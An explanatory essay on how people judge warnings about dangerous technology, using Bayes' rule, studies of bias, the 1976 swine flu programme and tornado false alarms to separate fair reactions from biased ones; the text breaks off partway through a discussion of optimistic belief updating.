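# How people receive warnings about advanced technology, and how to tell a biased reaction from a fair one

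## Warnings, forecasts and what counts as a biased reaction

A forecast is a claim about how likely something is to happen, such as a seventy per cent chance of rain tomorrow. A warning is an unfavourable forecast joined to a call to do something about it. Scientists have long warned about those of their own inventions that were powerful enough to frighten them, and a few of these warnings concern the end of humanity. The psychology of judgement helps explain how people react to such warnings, and probability theory provides a standard for judging their reactions. Both are useful for deciding whether someone who shrugs or panics at a grave warning has reasoned badly.

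People can believe a warning's forecast without following its advice. A patient may believe everything he is told about his blood pressure and still refuse the pills. People can also act on a forecast they consider unlikely to come true. An official may evacuate a valley knowing that the chance of a flood is only one in twenty, because she thinks an unnecessary evacuation would do less harm than a flood in an occupied valley. Beliefs should depend on the evidence, but actions should also depend on the stakes. Much confusion about who is "overreacting" comes from judging actions by the evidence alone or beliefs by the stakes.

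The most serious warnings concern existential risk. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the usual definition, which covers any risk that could wipe out humanity, or the intelligent life that descends from it, prematurely, or could drastically and permanently ruin its chances of a worthwhile future. A tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow might therefore qualify, while a war that killed most people would not if the survivors eventually rebuilt. Bostrom suggests that the first clear scientific case came in 1945, when Robert Oppenheimer, who led the American atomic bomb project, ordered a study of whether the first test could set off a chain of nuclear reactions in the atmosphere. He reported that people who had examined the question typically put the total existential risk for this century at 10 to 20%, but added that such figures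 rely heavily on subjective judgement.

### Bias, honest mistakes and different starting points

Psychologists need a stricter definition of bias than the everyday sense of an unfair leaning. Hahn and Harris (2014), in *What Does It Mean to be Biased*, require an error that appears on average, recurs across different circumstances, and leaves the person worse off, primarily by making their judgments less accurate. They suggest that most research claiming to have found bias fails to meet at least one of these requirements. A bias is therefore a systematic departure from how far the evidence should move a person, and no one can identify it from a single answer.

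Suppose an engineer tells a town that the dam above it will probably fail within ten years and that people should move. Three residents listen to her and decide to stay. The hotel owner checks her report line by line for faults, though last year he accepted that the dam was sound after reading only part of a two-page letter. The schoolteacher misreads "six in ten" as "six in a thousand", a mistake she would correct at once if someone pointed it out. The retired surveyor inspected the dam for twenty years and remembers two earlier alarms over the same harmless crack. The new report raises his estimate of the risk, but his estimate was so low before that it is still low.

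The three look the same to an observer, but only the hotel owner shows signs of bias, and even with him one would want to see the pattern more than once. The schoolteacher has made an honest mistake. The surveyor has done nothing wrong. He began with a different prior, which is the probability a person gives a claim before hearing the new evidence. Two people with different priors can give a warning the same weight and still end up with very different probabilities. This is the correct result under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability. The outcome does not settle who was biased either, because even a best guess will sometimes be wrong, as Hahn and Harris stress. The surveyor's judgment could have been fair even if the dam later burst, and ten years without a flood would not show that the hotel owner's was.

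Priors also affect whom people trust. Most of what people know about distant dangers comes from others' reports, and a report that conflicts with what the hearer already believes is some evidence, though often weak, that the reporter is unreliable. Hahn and Harris describe a simulation in which artificial agents used Bayes' rule to revise both their beliefs and their trust in one another as reports came in. Most converged on the truth. The rest, though they followed the same rule, ended up believing a falsehood and distrusting everyone who disagreed with them. This suggests that a sceptic's distrust of the people giving a warning is not enough by itself to show "denial".

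A bias need not have a motive. In experiments in the 1960s, researchers drew coloured chips from one of two bags, one holding 60% red chips and 40% blue and the other the reverse, and asked participants how sure they were which bag it was. Participants revised their estimates in the right direction, but generally by less than Bayes' rule requires, even though they had little reason to prefer either bag. Some people who revise their beliefs too little after hearing a warning may be making the same ordinary error, without fear or vanity.

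### Three suspected causes of unfair rejection

When a sound warning goes unheeded, people usually give one of three explanations: the listeners wanted it to be false, they suspected the speaker of a hidden purpose, or they did not trust him because they did not know him.

Psychologists use the term "motivated reasoning" for thinking that is steered by what a person wants to conclude instead of by what is accurate. For example, a man who has fallen in love with a house orders a second survey after the first finds that the foundations are moving. A second survey is reasonable in itself, but his reaction is biased because he would never have ordered one if the first had found no problems.

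When a mechanic says the brakes need replacing, the driver may suspect a hidden intent, which is to sell brakes. People who warn about technology know that they face the same suspicion. Jacob Coxon, a researcher leaving the AI company Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that those who build AI believe it could kill everyone, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt" (quoted in LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'*, 2026).

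Suppose a stranger tells a walker that the bridge ahead is down. He thanks her and walks on, though he would have turned back if a friend had told him.

All three reactions can be fair. The mechanic earns money from brakes, and the walker doesn't know whether the passer-by sees well or is joking. A reaction becomes unfair only when the listener discounts the news more than is warranted by the speaker's interest or his own ignorance about the speaker, and this is much easier to allege than to show. Dan Kahan, a legal scholar who studies how people perceive risk, argued in Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?* that the charge is circular unless it identifies a concrete mechanism, such as a lopsided search for evidence. Without one, the only proof that someone believes a thing because it suits him is that it suits him. Hahn and Harris doubt that wanting an outcome directly raises the probability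 people give it, having found little evidence of this in decades of experiments.

### Why existential warnings are harder to receive

Warnings about the end of humanity lack nearly all of the evidence people use to judge a weather forecast or a doctor's warning. A forecaster who predicts rain finds out the next day whether she was right, and after a few hundred forecasts her listeners know how good she is. A doctor who warns a patient about a tumour can point to what happened to thousands of earlier patients.

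First, human extinction has never happened. Humanity has survived asteroids and volcanoes for hundreds of thousands of years, and Bostrom takes that as good evidence that they will not wipe it out in the next hundred. People have no such record of surviving new technologies. A record of survival is also a peculiar kind of evidence, because anyone alive to examine it will find no human extinction, however great the danger was.

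Warnings of extinction also lack feedback. People usually learn from a disaster by fixing what went wrong, but no one would survive an extinction to do that. And if a government takes a costly precaution and nothing happens, its citizens cannot easily tell whether the precaution worked or the danger was imaginary. So neither the people who give these warnings nor the people who dismiss them can build up the kind of track record that weather forecasters have.

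That leaves argument, which is often abstract. Bostrom concedes that most of the risk may lie in "rather speculative scenarios" to which no rigorous method assigns a precise probability. But reassurance has to rest on argument too, and a listener who cannot check the argument for danger usually cannot check the argument for safety either. Bostrom's reasoning shows how much a flaw in a reassuring analysis can matter. Suppose, with purely illustrative numbers, that an analysis puts the chance of some disaster at one in a million, but that one such analysis in a thousand contains a crucial flaw, and that the true chance in those cases is one in a hundred. The possibility of a flaw alone then contributes one chance in 100,000, ten times the figure in the analysis.

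The people giving these warnings are also less familiar to listeners than doctors are. As late as 2012, Bostrom described scholarly work on existential risk as rare, and listeners could not look to an established profession with licences and a reputation to lose.

The remedy for a technological danger can also be much more burdensome than carrying an umbrella in the rain. Giving up a dangerous line of research may require every state to join in, since a single defector could undo the benefit, and Bostrom thinks that some future dangers might even require states to monitor every significant group or individual within their territory. He acknowledges that speculative alarm can serve as an excuse for aggression, bloated security bureaucracies, and restrictions on civil liberties. A listener who balks at such remedies is weighing real drawbacks. The reasoning goes wrong only if the listener lets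 those drawbacks lower their estimate of the danger.

### Yudkowsky's survey of 2008

Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the California institute now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote the first survey of how human judgement might fail on this subject. *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2006), a draft that became a chapter of the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, considers how each of ten known weaknesses of judgement would affect someone thinking about extinction. He argued that people make their usual errors on this subject too, and that high stakes do not make anyone reason better.

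Several of the ten biases would lead people to take too little notice of warnings. People who live on flood plains tend to treat the worst flood they remember as the worst that can happen, and Yudkowsky inferred that people may underrate extinction because they have never experienced it. In one study, three groups were asked what they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 and 200,000 birds respectively from drowning in oil ponds. Their average answers were $80, $78 and $88, so a hundredfold rise in the number of deaths made little difference. People also look to each other for signs of alarm, and can miss a danger because everyone else seems calm. In an experiment where smoke seeped under the door of a waiting room, 75% of participants who sat alone reported it, compared with 10% of those who sat with two of the experimenters' confederates, who deliberately ignored the smoke.

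Other biases on the list make people more likely to believe a warning. Extra detail makes a story less probable, yet it often makes it more convincing. When professional forecasters rated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, those who read a version that also included a Russian invasion of Poland gave the higher probability, even though both events together cannot be more probable than the suspension alone. This error makes a vivid story of how the world ends more convincing, and Yudkowsky pointed out that it does the same for a detailed account of why everything will be fine. He also complained about journalists who bring up the *Terminator* films in stories about AI, as if a film were a precedent. Because the chapter describes biases in both directions, it does not prove that people underrate existential risk.

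The experiments Yudkowsky cited are about birds, smoke, diplomatic crises, students' thesis deadlines and the share of African countries in the United Nations. None is about extinction, and he acknowledged that no experimental literature on the psychology of existential risks yet existed, though he thought there should be one. The smoke experiment comes closest, because the danger was ambiguous and threatened the participants themselves, but smoke is visible and people can leave a waiting room in seconds. Yudkowsky also wrote that extinction seems to switch people into a different mode of thinking, so that those who would never hurt a child say that perhaps the species does not deserve to survive. He labelled this an anecdotal observation, but Bostrom later quoted the passage without the label.

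Some of the borrowed evidence also looks weaker now. Yudkowsky told his readers that critics had already tried the obvious objections and the results had held up, but Hahn and Harris, writing some years later, were less sure. For example, Yudkowsky cited a puzzle in which people try to discover a rule about sets of three numbers, and reported that only 21% guessed it. Hahn and Harris note that most participants in the original study eventually found the rule (the lower figure presumably counts first attempts), that they may not have wanted their guesses confirmed, and that their strategy works well in many realistic settings. The chapter is best read as a list of hypotheses, some of them good, about how people might misjudge existential warnings.

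### Why explaining a belief does not refute it

Anyone with a list of ten biases can find one that fits an opponent, and Yudkowsky recognized this danger. He cited experiments on political argument in which the better-informed participants were more prone to bias, because they had more knowledge to use against whatever they disliked. He closed by cautioning that any true but unwelcome idea will resemble some psychological error, and that critics should identify factual mistakes before discussing the psychology of the person who made them.

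The writer C. S. Lewis had made the same complaint decades earlier and named the vice Bulverism. In the passage that Futility Closet (2023) reprints, he imagines someone checking whether a man's belief that he has a healthy bank balance is wishful thinking. The person has to work through the sum, because studying the man will not settle the question. Asking why the man got it wrong is useful only if the sum turns out to be wrong. A reader commenting on A Pilgrim in Narnia's *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up* (2017) picks out the sentence that explains Bulverism's appeal, which says that the Bulverist thinks other people's beliefs have causes while his own have reasons.

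A speaker's motive doesn't refute a claim either. Farnam Street, a website about thinking and decisions, has a story about a girl who worried that her legs were fat. When her parents told her they weren't, she took this as proof that they were, because her parents obviously wanted to cheer her up and keep her quiet. Her parents did want that, but her legs were not fat.

Sceptics may reject a warning because they are frightened, paid or loyal to their friends, and believers may accept it because they enjoy the drama, miss religion or have a book to sell. These motives do not determine whether the warning is true. Bias can affect both the people who give a warning and the people who receive it. *The Effects of Cognitive Biases on Early Warning* (Woocher, 2008), a paper on forecasting armed conflict, traced bias in both analysts and the policymakers they warn.

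Lewis could tell his reader to do the sum because anyone can add up a bank account, but few people can check an argument about the end of humanity from beginning to end. They have to rely on what others tell them, so a speaker's motives do matter, because they affect how much his word is worth as evidence. Discovering a bad motive removes a reason for believing him, but it does not give a reason for believing the opposite.

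The first checks therefore cover how much a warning should change a listener's view, which we must know to call a reaction too weak or too strong, and whether people discount bad news. The next ones cover what the listener stands to lose, the motives of the person giving the warning, how much weight a stranger's word deserves, and how much experts disagree. The last check is for believing a warning too readily.

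## Working out how far a warning should move you

Bayes' rule gives the right size of reaction to a warning, and the arithmetic is easiest in odds. A probability of 2% is the same as odds of 2 to 98, or 1 to 49, meaning one case in which the danger is real for every 49 in which it is not. Revising a belief then takes a single multiplication:

odds after the warning = odds before the warning × likelihood ratio

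The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the warning is if the danger is real than if it is not. In the experiments with coloured chips, anyone could calculate it. Each red chip multiplies the odds on the mostly red bag by 60% divided by 40%, or 1.5. With a warning, the listener has to estimate both percentages from what he knows about the people who give warnings.

### One insider's warning

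Suppose a listener thinks there is a 2% chance that a new technology is catastrophically dangerous. An engineer who works on it then announces that it is. The listener estimates a 60% chance that an engineer in her position would speak out if the danger were real, since some would keep quiet out of loyalty or fear for their jobs. He estimates a 20% chance that she would speak out if there were no danger, since engineers make mistakes and quarrel with their employers. By his estimates, the warning is three times as likely if the danger is real, so it triples the odds from 1:49 to 3:49 and raises the probability from 2% to about 5.8%.

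Suppose 20 of 1,000 such technologies are dangerous. Engineers warn about 12 of the 20 dangerous ones and about 196 of the 980 harmless ones. That makes 208 warnings, of which 12, or 5.8%, are correct. A listener who hears a warning is therefore right to be nearly three times as worried as before, even though the engineer is probably wrong.

One can also work backwards from someone's reaction to the ratio it implies. A listener who moves from 2% to 2.1% implies a ratio of about 1.05. Another who moves from 2% to 40% implies a ratio of about 33, which would mean that engineers on harmless projects raise the alarm less than 2% of the time. Either listener might be right about engineers. But if both had accepted the figures of 0.6 and 0.2 beforehand, the first has reacted too little and the second too much. Changing those figures only after hearing the engineer is a reason to suspect bias.

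Silence is also evidence. If the engineer had said nothing, the ratio would have been 0.4 divided by 0.8, or one half, and the listener's 2% should have fallen to about 1%. Anyone who would take a warning as a sign of danger has to take its absence as a sign of safety, though often a weak one. We can therefore test a listener who is never worried by asking how he reacts to both. He is not being fair if silence reassures him because engineers would speak up if something were wrong, and warnings also reassure him because engineers want attention.

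### How much suspicion can do

Now suppose the listener suspects that engineers on this project would raise the alarm whether or not there was danger, perhaps because frightening claims make a product sound powerful, as some people suspect of AI companies. He raises his estimate of the probability of a warning if the project is harmless from 0.2 to 0.55. The ratio drops to about 1.09, and his belief rises only from 2% to about 2.2%. If his suspicion is well founded, he is right to give the warning almost no weight.

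His belief still has not fallen below 2%. Distrusting the engineer can leave her warning with no weight, but it cannot make the warning evidence of safety unless she would be more likely to warn when things are safe. If her probability of warning were 0.6 when the danger is real and 0.7 when it is not, his belief would drop to about 1.7%. This could happen if a company with a dangerous product silenced its staff, while a company with a harmless one let them talk. But "she is more likely to warn when things are safe" is a much stronger claim than "she has a reason to exaggerate", and the listener would need separate evidence for it. People often treat the weaker claim as if it were the stronger one, and so feel safer after hearing a warning they distrust than they did before.

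### Second warnings and copies of the first

If a second engineer who has examined the technology for herself gives the same warning, the listener can multiply the odds by 3 again. The odds become 9 to 49, a probability of about 15.5%. A third independent warning would raise the probability to about 36% and a fourth to about 62%, so independent warnings from a few people of modest reliability can justify a large change of mind.

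If the second engineer has only repeated what the first one said, her warning adds no evidence. She would have repeated it whether or not it was true, so the ratio for her warning is 1. Most real cases lie between this and full independence. Suppose she is equally likely to repeat her colleague or to judge for herself. Once the first engineer has warned, the second will warn with probability 0.8 if the danger is real and 0.6 if it is not. The ratio for her warning is then only 1.33, and the listener should go from 5.8% to about 7.5%, half of what he would reach if he treated her warning as independent.

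People can make the same mistake without copying each other, because they learned the same theory or used the same faulty instrument. Their agreement should move you more if they could be wrong for different reasons. The same applies to reassurance, so ten denials drafted by one press office should reassure you about as much as one.

The American swine flu alarm of 1976, described in Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, shows how this can go wrong. That January, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill, and one died after a forced march. The virus resembled the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. It also fitted several theories that flu specialists held at the time, including one that dangerous strains return every sixty or seventy years. President Gerald Ford asked the country's leading experts whether to vaccinate everyone,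 and they voted unanimously in favor, but the epidemic never came.

The experts' unanimous vote was weaker evidence than the same number of independent warnings, because they had drawn on the same outbreak and the same theories. If the theories were wrong, most of the experts would be wrong too. Several said afterwards that the meeting had felt like a formality. On an earlier committee, one member had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic, but the minutes record no real discussion of his idea. Hansen and Tickner conclude that advisers should be open about disagreement and not suggest a consensus that doesn't exist. A few known dissenters can make the majority's view stronger evidence for a listener, because they show that people were free to disagree.

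### When a small chance is enough to act on

Ford may still have been right to order the vaccine. He said that one ought to "gamble on the side of caution", and such a gamble is reasonable if the precaution saves more than it costs on average. It does so when the danger is more probable than the break-even probability, which is the cost of the precaution divided by the loss it would avoid. This threshold does not depend on how convincing the warning is.

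The vaccination programme had a budget of $135 million. The flu epidemic of 1957 had cost the United States about $7 billion in deaths, illness and lost work, and the 1968 epidemic about $3.9 billion. If the vaccine could have prevented a loss as large as the one in 1957, the programme was worth its budget as long as the chance of an epidemic was above about 1.9%. For a loss as large as the one in 1968, the chance had to be above about 3.5%. An official could therefore have reasonably voted for the vaccine even while thinking an epidemic very unlikely.

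These figures depend on assumptions, most of which fitted the programme poorly. One is that the precaution would be fully effective. If vaccination had prevented only half of the loss, the break-even figures would have doubled. Another is that the cost was known in advance, but the vaccine turned out to be linked to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare neurological disease. By mid-December 1976, officials had received reports of 107 cases, six of them fatal. Compensation and legal costs probably roughly matched the $100 million the federal government spent directly. Including those costs and the states' spending raises the break-even probability to about 3.2% or 5.7%, without counting any harm to victims beyond what compensation covered.

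The calculation also assumes that the choice is between acting now and never acting. The committee member who wanted to store the vaccine proposed a third option, which would have kept most of the protection while the evidence came in. However, the director of the Center for Disease Control reportedly thought that distributing the vaccine would take too long once people fell ill. Finally, the calculation assumes that a loss a thousand times as large is exactly a thousand times as bad, and that costs and losses count equally no matter who bears them.

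The break-even probability is hard to use for human extinction. If the loss is large enough, the figure falls below any probability that anyone could sensibly estimate, and every precaution against every conceivable catastrophe seems worth taking. Some of those precautions would conflict. A ban on a line of research might prevent one disaster but also the discovery that would have stopped another. For losses this large, the decision should depend on how much the precaution would lower the total risk, including any risk it creates, which is usually much harder to estimate than its cost.

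The break-even figure does at least separate disagreements about how likely the danger is from disagreements about when to act. Three people who all put the danger at 5.8% after the engineer's warning may have break-even figures of 1%, 4% and 10%. The first should have acted before she spoke, the second should act now, and the third should not act. They disagree about how the burden of acting compares with the harm it might prevent, and none of them is in denial or panicking.

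### Where the first number comes from

Bayes' rule shows how to update a probability but not what probability to start from. A listener who started at 0.5% would reach about 1.5% after the engineer's warning, and one who started at 10% would reach 25%. People can estimate a starting probability for a flood by counting past floods, but they have no such record for a technology that did not exist ten years ago.

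A listener might base his prior on a figure from specialists, such as the 10 to 20% that Bostrom reported for all existential risks this century. He should then avoid counting the same opinions twice. If his prior already reflects what the specialists think, he learns little when one of them repeats it in an interview.

Another way to judge a warning is to ask how often similar warnings came true. In *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) looked for false alarms among past health and environmental scares. They searched the literature and interviewed people from industry, universities, campaign groups and think tanks, and collected 88 cases that someone had called an overreaction. They counted a case as a false alarm if a regulator had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least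 "high confidence" (67% or more) that the risk did not exist. Only four cases met this definition. Hansen and Tickner later published the list, with a verdict on each case.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Second-hand smoke and lung cancer |
| The evidence is still undecided | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Nobody regulated it | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| The critics considered only one of several risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
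| The remedy would have created another risk | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu, saccharin, food irradiation, Southern corn leaf blight |

Finding only four false alarms among 88 cases does not mean that 95% of warnings are sound. The largest group, 32 hazards, is still undecided, and if all of them turned out to be harmless, the number of false alarms would rise to 36, or 41% of the total. The definition of a false alarm also leaves out warnings that regulators rejected, such as the claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism. Large studies found no such link, so a listener who wants to know how often warnings come true would count that claim as false. It is missing from the four only because health agencies went on recommending the vaccine.

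In *Regulatory False Positives*, Louis Anthony Cox (2007) argued that Hansen and his co-authors had labelled highly uncertain risks as real on questionable grounds, for example by treating deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values, or disputed statistical associations as proof of a cause. He wrote that such criteria could classify even an imaginary risk as real, which might explain why the team found so few false alarms. Acid rain shows how much can depend on the criteria. Critics had said that it posed little or no threat to American forests, crops, lakes or health. A federal research programme reported in 1996 that most forests were not known to have suffered, but that some sensitive ones had, especially high-altitude spruce and fir forests in the eastern states. Hansen and Tickner class the risk as real, but someone who had heard that the forests were dying might have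 concluded from the same findings that the warning was a false alarm.

The researchers looked only at warnings that somebody had already called exaggerated, which should have made false alarms easier to find. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, two volumes of case studies published in 2001 and 2013, has the opposite slant. Most of its cases, such as lead in petrol and mercury poisoning, are hazards for which people ignored early warnings. The editors of the first volume asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution and received none they thought suitable. The two volumes prove that ignoring sound warnings has done great harm, but they can't be used to estimate how often warnings prove right, because the editors chose cases in which they did.

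Hansen and Tickner nevertheless conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed dangers. To establish that, someone would have to list every serious warning made in some field over some period, before knowing how any of them turned out, and then follow them all up, which neither collection does.

Even a complete list would leave some warnings hard to score, because people acted on them. In the late 1970s, American scientists worried that the nitrites used to cure bacon formed substances that cause cancer. Regulators still allowed nitrites, which also prevent botulism, but required producers to use less and to add a form of vitamin C that blocks the harmful reaction. Within about twenty years, the nitrite left in cured meat had fallen to a fifth of its earlier level. Two critics later listed the episode among the greatest unfounded health scares of recent times. If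 the changes prevented some cancers, no one can identify the people who would have had them.

The difficulty is worse for warnings of extinction. Anyone alive to check past warnings that humanity would end will find that they were all wrong, however great the dangers were. On this argument, our survival has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it is no evidence of how great the dangers were. Some people reject the argument, because a prisoner who survives a firing squad has good reason to think that the marksmen meant to miss, even though he could not have observed his own death. It is safer to look at disasters that leave survivors. We would often expect a technology that was likely to kill everyone to kill smaller numbers first, or come close to doing so, so a record of few accidents or near misses is some evidence of safety. That evidence is weaker if the danger would arrive all at once.

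A long list of failed prophecies is still a fair reason to start with a low prior, but it does not show that the people who give warnings are poor judges. In the example of the 1,000 technologies, engineers were three times as likely to warn about a dangerous technology as about a harmless one, yet 94% of their warnings were false because dangerous technologies were rare. Someone who starts at 2% because most such warnings fail, and then ignores the engineer for the same reason, is counting the same fact twice.

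### What repeated false alarms do to an audience

Researchers can score tornado warnings by checking whether a tornado touched down in the warned area. By that standard, about three in four American tornado warnings are false alarms. Many forecasters fear that people will learn to ignore the sirens as a result.

The evidence on whether false alarms lead people to ignore later warnings is mixed. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared casualties across the United States from 1986 to 2004. Other things being equal, tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of past warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share, a typical difference between areas, was associated with 12 to 29% more deaths and 14 to 32% more injuries. But casualty figures do not show whether anyone heard a warning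 and chose to ignore it.

Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, asked people soon after severe storms what they had done. Residents of counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken shelter or any other protective step. Yet about 65% of residents rated the frequency of false alarms at only 1 or 2 on a scale of ten, and residents' impressions of the frequency did not predict what they did. People seemed to respond less without having consciously concluded that the warnings were unreliable. The researchers urged caution about their result and noted that most earlier studies of hurricanes, tornadoes and floods had found no such effect.

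A later, larger study did not find this effect. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 adults in the south-eastern states and compared their answers with their counties' false-alarm records. The actual share of false alarms did not predict whether people took protective action, and people who believed false alarms were common were, surprisingly, more likely to take it. The actual share may have shown no effect partly because it varied so little between counties. On average, 87 or 88% of a county's warnings had been false, and about 30% of respondents lived in counties where every warning had been false.

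The claim that false alarms always wear out an audience is too strong. The UCL Warning Research Centre's briefing *False alarms and near misses* (2023) comes close to making it when it states that warnings of hazards with many false alarms become less effective over time. The briefing also says that agencies can reduce scepticism by being open, and there is some experimental support for one kind of openness, which is giving a probability. Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn of the University of Washington studied warnings of winter weather, and Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) reports that people trusted and followed the warnings more when they included a probability. A forecaster who has said "30%" has not been proved wrong when nothing happens. Lowering the rate of false alarms made no significant difference to whether people complied,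 according to Lim and colleagues' summary of the same research.

A listener who gives less weight to a source with many false alarms may be reasoning well, because the source's record is evidence of how often it warns when there is no danger. But it is a mistake to conclude that a warning is not worth acting on just because it is probably false. When three in four tornado warnings are false, a warning still means a one-in-four chance of a tornado somewhere in the area, and sheltering in a basement takes only a few minutes. Even if the chance for any particular house is far smaller, it may well be high enough to justify going downstairs.

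### How fair people can move apart

Two people may hear the same warning and end up further apart without either being irrational. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014) showed this with the odds form of Bayes' rule in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, though psychologists have often taken such a split as proof that at least one person is irrational. If two people differ only in their priors, they share a likelihood ratio, and fair reasoning must move them in the same direction. They can fairly move in opposite directions if they also disagree about some other fact that affects what the evidence means.

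Jern and his co-authors give the example of an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones. Alice and Bob both correctly see that White is winning. Alice thinks Smith is playing White and concludes that he is the better player, while Bob thinks Smith is playing Black and concludes that Jones is better. Similarly, suppose a listener thinks companies silence their staff when a product is dangerous and let them talk when it is harmless. He could fairly become less worried after the engineer's warning, while a neighbour who doesn't share that assumption could fairly become more worried. They should be arguing about how companies treat their engineers, because that is where their assumptions differ.

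In a 1991 experiment by the psychologist Scott Plous, supporters and opponents of nuclear power read the same account of a real breakdown that operators had safely contained. Supporters became surer that nuclear power was safe, and opponents became surer that it was not. Jern and colleagues suggest that supporters may have expected breakdowns even in a safe industry and taken the containment as good news, while opponents thought a safe industry would not have breakdowns at all.

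In a 1979 experiment, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two invented studies, one finding that it deters crime and one finding that it does not, and each side became more convinced of its own view. Suppose Alice is 80% sure that the penalty deters crime, but believes that most experts disagree and that studies tend to be unreliable when the experts are wrong. The experts' bias could then easily have produced the study against her view, whereas the study supporting her view went against that bias. Bob has the opposite beliefs. With the probabilities that Jern and colleagues assigned, the same two studies move Alice from 80% to about 88% and Bob from 20% to about 12%, though neither makes a mistake in reasoning.

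Nobody knows whether the people in these experiments reasoned this way, and Jern and colleagues do not claim that they did. To test the idea, the researchers gave 417 people a medical puzzle that let the researchers control the background beliefs. Participants saw a chart of how common four invented diseases were, judged which of two classes a patient's disease belonged to, and then saw two test results that contradicted each other. In one version, the chart gave good reason to dismiss one of the results, so a fair reasoner would become surer of the first judgment. When participants were reminded that both tests could not be right, 43% became surer, compared with 22% in a control group. In a version where a fair reasoner should have become less sure, 63% did so, compared with 39%. Background beliefs therefore changed people's reactions in the right direction, but many participants still got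 it wrong, and without the reminder the most common response in the first version was to become less sure. The researchers called this "qualified support".

Fair divergence can occur without carefully chosen probabilities. Jern and colleagues assigned probabilities at random in the kinds of situation where it is possible, and it occurred in about 5 to 12% of trials. They concluded that it is not uncommon in those situations. Still, anyone who offers it as an excuse should be able to name the background fact on which the two sides differ and explain why they believed their version of it before the argument began.

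The philosopher Kevin Dorst points out in *Rational Polarization* that, under the standard Bayesian assumptions, a person's present opinion must equal the average of the opinions he expects to hold later. If he expected new evidence to move him in a particular direction on average, he should have moved already. The listener in the engineer example meets this condition. He expects a 21% chance of hearing a warning, which would raise his estimate to 5.8%, and a 79% chance of hearing nothing, which would lower it to 1%. Weighted by those chances, the two estimates average 2%, which is his present estimate. Yet people can often predict which way their opinions will drift, for instance when they choose which university to attend or which commentators to follow. Jern and colleagues' account does not cover this predictable drift, which is a further limit. Dorst thinks such drift can be rational,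 but he has to give up some of the standard assumptions to say so.

Before reading the next warning or rebuttal, a listener can ask how he expects it to change his estimate of the danger. He can fairly expect that he will probably end up less worried. Someone who puts a danger at 10% should think it 90% likely that a complete investigation would reassure him. This expectation isn't biased, because the large chance of a small fall in his estimate balances the small chance of a steep rise. But if he expects his estimate to fall on average, even after allowing for the chance that the warning turns out to be right, then either his present estimate is too high or he is not planning to read fairly.

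## Testing whether people discount bad news

Many psychologists believe that people routinely revise their beliefs more after good news than after equally informative bad news, a bias called asymmetric updating or the optimistic update bias. If it is real and general, it offers a simple explanation of why people take serious warnings lightly. But much of the evidence comes from a single experimental task, and two groups of researchers have long disagreed about whether the task measures a bias or only creates the appearance of one.

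### Estimating the same risk twice

*How unrealistic optimism is maintained in the face of reality* (Sharot, Korn and Dolan, 2011) introduced the task. Participants in a brain scanner estimated their chance of experiencing each of 80 misfortunes, including robbery and Alzheimer's disease. After each estimate, they saw how often that misfortune happens to people living in similar circumstances. Once they had gone through the full list, they immediately estimated each risk again.

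The researchers illustrated the task with an average cancer risk of 30%. One participant first estimates her own risk at 40%. The average is good news for her, and she lowers her estimate to 31%, moving 9 of the 10 points towards the average. Another participant first estimates his at 10%. The average is bad news for him, and he raises his estimate only to 14%, moving 4 of the 20 points.

Fifteen of the 19 participants, who were aged 19 to 27, revised their estimates more after good news than after bad news. In all 19, the gap between the first estimate and the average predicted the size of the revision more strongly when the news was good (mean coefficient 0.72, against 0.33 for bad news). Participants remembered the good and bad figures equally well, so forgetting did not explain the difference. On half of the trials they estimated the chance that the misfortune would *not* happen, so good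 news was not always a low number.

Nineteen people is a small sample, but other experiments with the same task have found the same pattern. In Kappes and Sharot's *The automatic nature of motivated belief updating*, 49 participants changed their estimates by an average of 10.7 points after good news and 7.9 after bad, so they did respond to bad news, but only about three quarters as much as to good news.

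Kappes and Sharot tested whether people argue themselves out of bad news, as a smoker might by recalling that his grandfather smoked and lived to 100. Participants had to remember a password while reading the average rates, which should have made it harder to invent excuses. They learned less overall, but the gap between how much they learned from good and bad news stayed the same. If the gap is a bias, it does not depend on deliberate excuses, so people can be biased without making any.

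### How a fair reasoner can look optimistic

Shah, Harris and colleagues (2016) argued in *A pessimistic view of optimistic belief updating* that the pattern is a statistical artefact. Their team included Hahn and Harris, whose strict definition of bias began this discussion. They pointed out that a person's own risk can differ from the average. A man who exercises and has never smoked may have good reason to put his risk of a heart attack below the average, and he should keep that adjustment when he learns what the average is. To judge his revision, a researcher needs to know what he previously thought the average was, but participants in the original task were not asked.

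Garrett and Sharot (2017), in *Optimistic update bias holds firm*, reject the objection but give a clear example of its first step. Someone puts his own chance of being robbed at 10% and the average person's at 40%. He then learns that the average is 30%. This is good news, because robbery is rarer than he thought. But the task counts it as bad news, because 30% is higher than his own 10%.

Bayes' rule gives the correct revision. His first answers imply that his odds of being robbed are one sixth of the average person's (1 to 9, compared with 2 to 3). One sixth of the true average odds of 3 to 7 is 1 to 14, a probability of about 6.7%. He should therefore lower his estimate by 3.3 points, but the task would then count him as having heard bad news and revised his estimate in the wrong direction.

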